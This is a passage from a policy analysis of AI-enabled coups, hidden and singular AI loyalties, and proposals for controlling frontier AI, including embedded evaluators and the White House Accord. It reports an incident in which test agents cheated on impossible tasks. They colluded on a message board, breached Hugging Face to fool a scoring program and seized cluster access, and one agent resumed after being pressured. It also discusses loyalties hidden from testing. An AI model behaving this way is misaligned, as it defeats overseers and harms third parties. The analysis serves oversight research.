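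The Pentagon could reduce this danger by letting a named officer override a refusal, and keeping a record that Congress can inspect. The president in the assassination scenario could try to use the same override, but she would need an officer willing to authorise a murder under his own name. Her orders would not be a valid defence for him, just as Medina's were not for Calley.

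## Why it matters who controls a powerful AI system

The president in the assassination scenario could get past an AI agent's refusal if one officer agreed to override it. Rulers who break the law have usually needed far more help than that. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this need. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who wants to take or keep power unlawfully needs many people to cooperate.
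2. Capable AI systems could do those people's work.
3. The systems may obey only a few controllers.
4. So a small group could take or keep power unlawfully.

The conclusion is only that this could happen. But it depends on all three premises being true in the same country at the same time, so evidence against any one of them weakens the argument.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, distinguishes two kinds of coup in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). In a military coup, part of the armed forces overthrows the government. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on his power one by one, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. His main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades. Davidson thinks mature democracies resist military coups well but executive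 coups less well, and he expects AI to make executive coups in particular more likely.

### Loyalty and access

Davidson and his co-authors worry about three things: singular loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access.

AI systems with singular loyalty follow one person instead of an institution or the law. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be, so Davidson thinks a president would get little help from them in an executive coup. He says it might be legal under current law to program military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief. Law-following AI is one proposal for preventing this.

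A system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve an institution but would take someone else's side in a crisis. Tests could easily miss this. If the hidden behaviour appears in one situation in a million, testers who try 10,000 situations have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

Exclusive access gives a few people a much more capable system than anyone else has. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that build them. Some employees may use them with fewer safeguards than customers get, and the company can use them to build still better ones. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could accumulate power this way without anyone outside noticing. They acknowledge that very little is public about how companies use their own systems, so this is a scenario they have not observed.

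### How many people have to agree?

Suppose a coup needs 100 people, any one of whom could stop it by refusing, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If obedient AI systems do the work of 95 of them, the plotters need only five people, and the chance that none of the five refuses is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

But people in a coup watch one another. Suppose the coup looks likely to win nine times in ten, and each person then refuses with a probability of 1%. The other one time in ten, it looks likely to fail, and each person refuses with a probability of 41%. The average probability of refusal is still 5%, but the chance that none of the 100 people refuses is now about 33%. In the extreme case, either everyone refuses or nobody does, and the coup goes ahead 95% of the time, however many people it needs.

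A single refusal also may not stop anything. The two officials who refused to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor did not save his job. If the plotters can do without nine of the 100 people, they will probably succeed even when everyone decides independently. The table gives the chance that the coup goes ahead:

| How people decide | 100 people, one refusal stops it | Five people, one refusal stops it | 100 people, ten refusals stop it |
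|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.6% | 77% | 97% |
| By whether the coup looks likely to win | 33% | 86% | 90% |
| All alike | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The need for many people to carry out a plot protects a democracy mainly when each person is indispensable and decides independently. Replacing people with AI helps plotters most in that case and hardly at all when everyone would have followed the crowd anyway. Copies of a single model resemble people who follow the crowd, because they share the same training, so a hundred copies may offer no more protection than one.

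### What plotters need from other people

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coups between 1950 and 2000 for his book *Seizing Power*. According to Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), Singh counted an attempt whenever part of the military, police or security forces took explicit action to overthrow the government. He counted it as successful if a substantively different government replaced the old one for at least a week. Most countries had at least one coup attempt in those years.

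A personal research page, *Coups and regimes*, lists 491 coup attempts, of which about half (245) succeeded. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, uses a theoretical model to argue that this rate is weak evidence about the governments under attack, because plotters wait until their chances of success justify the risk of execution. If he is right, AI that made coups easier might lead to more attempts while the success rate stayed near half.

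Singh thinks a coup's success depends on what soldiers expect one another to do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers can't easily tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and that choosing the losing side is extremely dangerous. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look inevitable. They may seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or call the senior officers to a meeting, tell them everyone present has already agreed, and wait to see if anybody objects. Senior officers are better placed to create this impression, and coups led by people of higher rank succeed more often, according to Australian Outlook.

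The first premise is therefore too strong for military coups. Plotters need a few well-placed people to act and most of the others to do nothing. In Capozza's model, only arms, command and closeness to the centre of power have value, and extra numbers have none. Davidson accepts much of this, and thinks a tenth of an army could win even if most of the rest opposed it, as long as the opponents didn't know how many of them there were.

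AI would then make little difference to the size of the group that seizes power, which was already small, but it could matter more afterwards. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it ran the country. The soldiers could take the capital but couldn't make everyone else do their jobs properly. If AI could do those jobs, discontented people would have less bargaining power.

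An executive coup needs years of cooperation from officials who draft the orders, investigate opponents and count the votes, so the first premise applies to it much better.

AI could also change what soldiers expect of one another. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others will. Once a government has survived an attempt, officers may stay loyal however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to. An automated army would have no such expectations unless its makers built them in. Davidson considers a force in which 10% of the systems are secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis. The 10% would be enough to carry out a coup, so training military AI to stay out of politics would help whoever moved first.

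Anderson doubts that such models explain much without the country's history. A coup in a country used to coups differs from Augusto Pinochet's in Chile, which broke with a tradition of democratic transitions. This is a good reason not to apply Ghana's experience directly to the United States. New rulers also need legitimacy in the long run, but AI might reduce that need by making it easier to impose the controls that Scharpf thought would have to replace legitimacy.

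### Which people could AI replace now?

No government could replace its soldiers with today's AI. Even drones that choose their own targets need people to arm, fuel and repair them, and Lindsay expects armies that adopt AI to depend on more people. The work of an executive coup is easier to automate because it is largely office work.

An investigation of rogue AI agents at OpenAI in 2026 gives some idea of how well current systems can do skilled office work. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe analyzing about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, in six days on OpenAI's premises. They left most of the analysis to AI agents, which used about $400,000 of computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators could not have covered so much material in that time without AI. But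 the agents made mistakes that nobody noticed for a while, and the investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

A ruler might not mind such mistakes in a list of disloyal officials, but would mind them a great deal in the systems that keep the electricity on. So the second premise is already partly true of surveillance and paperwork, but not of an army or most manual work.

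### Opponents with AI of their own

A would-be autocrat also faces courts, legislators, state governors and companies, all of which can use AI too. Executive coups usually involve a long struggle with such opponents. In April 2002 Venezuelan officers detained President Hugo Chávez, but he was back in office two days later. Davidson argues that a leader with exclusive access to much better AI than his opponents had would have an advantage at every stage of such a struggle.

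No American president now has exclusive access to the best AI models. Several developers sell models with roughly similar abilities to anyone who pays, and when Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, his opponents could still use it. Exclusive access would become a serious danger if one developer pulled far ahead, or if the government reserved the best models for itself.

AI might even help to prevent coups. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that better surveillance could expose a group plotting one. That would work against a few colonels, but not in an executive coup, where the plotters control the surveillance.

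### Do the systems obey?

The third premise, that AI systems do what their controllers want, does not always hold. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone without internet access. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents discovered one another on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how to fool the test's scoring program. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

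OpenAI could stop these agents, but only once it noticed what they were doing. They broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. That day, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

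Disobedient agents can't be relied on to ruin a coup, since an agent that ignores its developer's limits may also ignore a constitution. During the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined to help their "peers". They also influenced each other's decisions. One agent stopped because it judged the action unauthorised, then carried on after another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused and left, but hundreds continued.

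The incident is weaker evidence about the models ordinary customers use, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for these tests. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Developers can apparently make agents far more obedient, so the third premise may become more accurate over time.

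In the meantime, a plotter would have to choose between keeping the usual safeguards, which might make the agents refuse his orders, and removing them, which would leave him unsure whose aims the agents would pursue. A reader replying to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued similarly that someone attempting such a coup has to trust AI to seize power and can't easily use people to keep it under control, so systems with aims of their own could take power instead. If the third premise fails, then, the plotter may lose without any other person gaining power.

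### The controller's character and the power to remove him

The aims and character of whoever controls a powerful AI system affect what they will try to do with it. Their accountability depends on who can remove them if they misuse it.

Good character protects the public only for as long as the same person stays in charge. If each new controller has a 90% chance of being trustworthy, the chance that ten in a row are trustworthy is about 35%. A rule for removing bad controllers can outlast all of them, but it works only if someone discovers the abuse in time and the controller can't block his own removal. AI could make this harder in different ways for a president, a general and a chief executive:

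| Controller | Who can remove him | How AI could weaken that power |
|---|---|---|
| President | Voters at an election, or Congress by impeachment | AI systems replace the officials who would have refused to help him stay |
| General | The president, at once | The forces he commands obey him personally |
| Chief executive of an AI developer | The company's directors, and indirectly its shareholders | He has better AI than anyone else, or his products are secretly loyal to him |

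Whether a president can be held accountable matters more than who the president is. Voters can't be sure of a candidate's character, and the AI systems a president builds will pass to a successor they don't yet know. But a second-term president can't run for reelection, and the Senate has never convicted an impeached president. A president's character matters most at the end of the term, when the president has to decide whether to leave office.

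A general needs accountability even more than an elected leader does, because nobody elected him. His character becomes decisive in the rare case when two people both claim to be president and he has to choose whom to obey. If automated forces followed whoever held the right credentials, that choice would pass to the people who issue the credentials.

It currently matters more who a chief executive is, because the public has so little power over him. Even his directors may have less power than they think. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but almost all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Davidson counts the need for other people's cooperation as a protection, but in this case it forced the only body entitled to remove Altman to take him back. If AI did most of the employees' work, a board could dismiss a chief executive without fearing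 a walkout, but a chief executive could also ignore any engineers who objected to what he was building.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack similarly depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they praised OpenAI for setting an "excellent precedent". But the agreed terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards from the inquiry, and the company could remove non-public information from what they published. A commenter on the LessWrong post of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted the law to require such investigations, like those that follow air crashes. The commenter has a point, since another company could have refused to let the investigators in.

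Accountability could also disappear for good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a regime can hardly ensure that its human supporters will always stay loyal, but that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters. Once a controller had such supporters, nobody could remove him, and the public could rely only on his character.

### Is safety all that matters?

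If nobody can control a powerful AI system, it matters little who is nominally in charge. The Hugging Face attack gives this view some support, since neither Altman's character nor the board's power to dismiss him could have stopped agents that nobody was watching. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

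Someone who wants to use an AI system to seize power also needs it to do what they want reliably. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a powerful system escapes control, and a 10% chance that, if it doesn't, its controller uses it to seize power. The total risk is 28% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10). Perfect obedience would cut the risk to 10%, while a perfectly trustworthy controller would cut it to 20%. With these numbers, keeping the system under control should come first, but it can't remove the danger by itself.

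Even if a safe AI system would refuse to help with a coup, somebody would have to decide what counts as a coup, train the system to recognise one, and keep others from changing the training later. Those people would have a good deal of control over the system, so it would still matter who they were and who could remove them.

Technical safety also depends on accountability. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, but it also found weaknesses in how its staff passed on warnings. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board, and the tests resumed. The agents might never have reached Hugging Face if someone with the authority to stop the tests had known in early July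 what that team knew in May. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who may approve restarting it.

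## Proposed arrangements for controlling the most capable AI

OpenAI wrote those rules for itself and can change them without asking anyone outside the company. Proposals for controlling the most capable AI differ mainly in who would write such rules and who could enforce them. Under the four main designs, different people could instruct a system, see its instructions and stop it:

| | Who could give orders | Who could see them | Who could stop them |
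|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies under regulation | The company and its customers | The company, and a regulator as far as the law allows | The company, a regulator or a court |
| Public-private partnership | The company, and officials within the terms of the agreement | Both partners | Either partner, if the agreement says so |
| Single national project | The president and his appointees | Cleared officials and a few members of Congress | The president, or Congress by refusing money |
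| Multinational body | A council of member states | The members' inspectors | The council, or whichever country hosts the computers |

### Private companies under regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual proposal for regulating AI companies. A public authority would set safety standards, require developers to register and report on their most capable models, and enforce the standards, perhaps through licences. Company executives would still decide what to build and whom to serve.

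Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not cover what the company does with it beforehand. Stix and colleagues propose checks before a company uses a new system internally. One team would monitor the system, a board would supervise decisions about using it, and selected government agencies would receive a description of the system's abilities and safeguards. Employees would get only as much access as their work required. Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could cover internal use, so regulators may not always need a new law.

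This design keeps several developers in business, and a company can challenge the regulator in court, as Anthropic challenged the Pentagon. The design fails when the regulator knows too little, or takes longer to judge a model than the company takes to replace it. An internal board is faster, but its members may be reluctant to refuse a chief executive who picked them.

### Government as partner or part-owner

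In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Cheng and Katzke expected the American government to tighten its control over AI companies through a range of policy tools instead of taking them over. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could tell the government about their internal systems in exchange for energy and better security. The Pentagon's planned AI Arsenal would add physical control through government ownership of the data centres, so only the government could switch off a model during a dispute.

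The government can also buy part of a company, but the size of its stake doesn't determine how much control it gets. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, with no seat on the board and a promise to vote with the board on most matters. It got more control from the single "golden share" it had obtained in US Steel two months earlier, which lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI developer could let the president veto the release of a model or the removal of the chief executive, depending on its terms.

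A government that owns shares in an AI developer also has a reason to regulate it lightly. If the government owned 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion, a safety pause that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost the government $20 billion. Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate defence panel wants to limit the Pentagon's direct investments, create a board to oversee them and require briefings. Those measures would help Congress see what the Pentagon owns. They would do less to address the main danger of a partnership, which is that the government and the company stop checking each other. For example, a president could protect a company from regulators while the company gave him AI that his opponents couldn't get.

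### A single national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that leaving the work to start-ups would be like developing the atomic bomb by "letting Uber just improvise". He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years and produce systems far more capable than people, which would give their owner a decisive military advantage. He thought the companies could not protect such systems from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command them.

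Aschenbrenner predicted a government project as well as recommending one. He thought that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would agree to join it and their best researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the arrangement to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than a seizure of the companies. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Two years later the government had not merged the companies, and Trump was praising them for policing themselves.

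Aschenbrenner's strongest argument is the one about chief executives, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But the Manhattan Project was a poor example of democratic control. Most members of Congress didn't know what they were funding, and Harry Truman received a full briefing only after he became president. The project also failed to keep its secrets, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

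### One project or several?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the institute Forethought examined whether Western projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, should merge into one. A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but it might also alarm China into racing harder. Its effect on security was unclear, because a single project would have fewer points of entry to protect but would be a more valuable target. Forethought leaned against a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power.

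Suppose each project has a 10% chance of having a leader who tries to seize power with its AI. If there is only one project, nobody else has comparable systems, and an attempt succeeds 80% of the time, the overall risk of a successful seizure is 8%. With five projects, there is a 41% chance that at least one leader tries. But if the other projects' systems defeat nine attempts in ten, the overall risk falls to about 5%. Five projects are more dangerous than one if each attempt succeeds more than about one time in six.

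Having several projects therefore protects the public only while they stay roughly level. Five projects give the country five chances of getting a bad leader, and if his project pulls far ahead, no rival will be strong enough to stop him. Competition also does little to prevent accidents. Five companies in a hurry may be more likely to lose control of a system than one project that can take its time.

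A national project probably could not wait. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, its rivals have good reason to attack before that country gets it, and a system that powerful may also escape its makers' control. Aschenbrenner would reply that an American lead gives time for safety work. That is true only if the president chooses to use the lead for safety, which would be hard to defend in a project whose purpose is to win.

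Among the American proposals, relying on several regulated companies seems safer for now than a national project, because no company has a long lead over the others. The case for a national project would become stronger if one company gained such a lead and nobody could hold it accountable for its decisions.

### A multinational body

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single international laboratory as the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would prevent anyone else from developing it. This would give people who cannot vote in American elections some say through their governments, though many governments represent their people badly.

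Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) is based on a more modest precedent. Intelsat was an international organisation for communications satellites, led by the United States from 1964. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the United States began with 61% of the vote. Important decisions required the largest member's share of the vote plus another 12.5 percentage points. The United States could therefore block any such decision, but it needed the support of some partners to pass one.

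An AI body with the same rule would formally let allies stop an American president from acting alone, but the president could still send troops into any data centres in the United States. Spreading the computers among several countries would make that harder, but it would also give spies more places to attack.

Rival states would first have to agree to put AI under a worldwide body. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority but wanted to keep its own bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. AI would be harder to inspect than atomic energy because a government can copy a stolen model onto other computers but can't copy uranium.

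### Safeguards for any of the designs

Requiring several people to approve a dangerous action makes it harder for one person to misuse a system. Suppose three officials must all agree before anyone removes a model's safeguards, and each would approve one wrongful request in ten. If they judge independently, a wrongful request succeeds one time in a thousand. But if each official is out of reach 5% of the time, a legitimate request would be delayed about 14% of the time. Requiring only two of the three to agree would reduce those delays to under 1%, but would let through about 3% of wrongful requests. Neither rule offers much protection if the president can dismiss all three.

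A rule like this suits decisions people can make in advance, such as training a new military model or changing whom it obeys, but not split-second decisions like those in air defence.

Independent auditors can find misuse that the people in charge have hidden. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the government place auditors inside AI companies, as it places resident inspectors at nuclear power stations. Auditing records afterwards hardly slows anyone's work, but each auditor is another person who might leak secrets or have them stolen by hackers. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets will attract more skilled attackers.

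Congress and the courts could also receive models as capable as the president's. This would prevent the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors argue could enable a coup. Congress's auditors, for example, could use such a model to search millions of targeting logs. However, there would be more copies to guard, and a capable model is of limited use to a committee that can't get the logs.

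Published rules on whom a model must obey would make it harder to build a system that secretly follows one person. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the document covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so voters can't tell from it whom a military version would obey. A government could say publicly whom its own military models must obey without revealing much secret information. Outsiders would also have to test the models, because a published rule doesn't prove that anyone trained a model to follow it.

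Whistleblowers can reveal problems that auditors didn't think to ask about. Wasil and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose worried employees could warn the government but don't know whom to call. They propose regular interviews with employees and a hotline staffed by trained specialists. Employees may still expect to lose their jobs for speaking up. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC report, OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

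The published facts don't show who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Since January 2026, California has protected some AI employees who report catastrophic risks. The law covers reports to the authorities or within the company, so it may not protect an engineer who confides in an outside evaluator. Wider protection would make secrets harder to keep, because a disgruntled employee or a spy could claim to be a whistleblower. Protecting only reports made to people with security clearances would reduce that danger in military work.

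### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some of these safeguards now exist in voluntary form. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

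In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives the terms, citing TechCrunch. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can have them remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model design details. METR can say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs the company's permission to publish.

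OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to subvert human control |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | A six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
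| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These terms are narrower than Anthropic's for METR. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work.

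Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. He is right, since ordinary employees don't need permission to talk to their colleagues. The rule about unapproved contacts is especially damaging because the people with the most to report may be the least willing to let the company know. However, one term helps outsiders judge the result, because OpenAI lets Apollo Research publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

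Executives at both companies still give the orders. The evaluators can see some of what follows, but they can't stop a training run. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors regulators station permanently in large banks. But those inspectors work for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Courts have more power. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Evaluators' reports could give such a lawsuit better evidence, which also gives companies a reason to limit evaluators' access.

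Payment can also weaken evaluators' independence. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for its evaluation and runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it easier for it to publish findings a developer dislikes.

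### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page agreement. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire or work with an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board supervise all three. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

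The Accord leaves each company in charge of its own systems. The board committee could insist on changes, but no official can punish a company for breaking the promise. The companies do concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

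A law requiring what the companies promised would still leave a gap. They promised controls to make sure that their technology "behaves as intended". Such controls might have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, but they would not catch a model that a chief executive had made loyal to himself, because it would be behaving as he intended. An auditor would also need to check who may instruct the model and whether anyone has secretly changed who may do so.

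### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

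According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, ending on 12 February 2027. The leaders commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The White House said they did not discuss new laws or rules. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

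Michael is to build a system through which companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But Michael wrote the risk assessment of Anthropic during their contract dispute, and he also has to get AI into the armed forces quickly. Developers may hesitate to tell him about faults that he could use against them in the next contract dispute. He may also be reluctant to publicise faults in models that the Pentagon depends on. Having companies report to an incident office with no role in buying AI would avoid both problems.

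The published accounts describe no power for the Force itself to halt a model, so its leaders have to rely on the powers of their existing jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, can investigate and sue companies. The Justice Department has set up a task force as its contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. This should prevent duplicated cases, but it also gives political appointees a chance to discourage a case against a favoured company.

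Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. That is a legitimate concern for a director of national intelligence, but it gives the Force a reason to tolerate risks that a separate regulator might not. The Force's reporting line is a larger weakness. If the White House misused a model and a developer reported it, the report would go to people the president can dismiss. Congress could require companies to send the same reports to its intelligence committees. Without that law, the committees would have to ask for them, and under Executive Order 14438 a contractor may have to tell the White House about the request.
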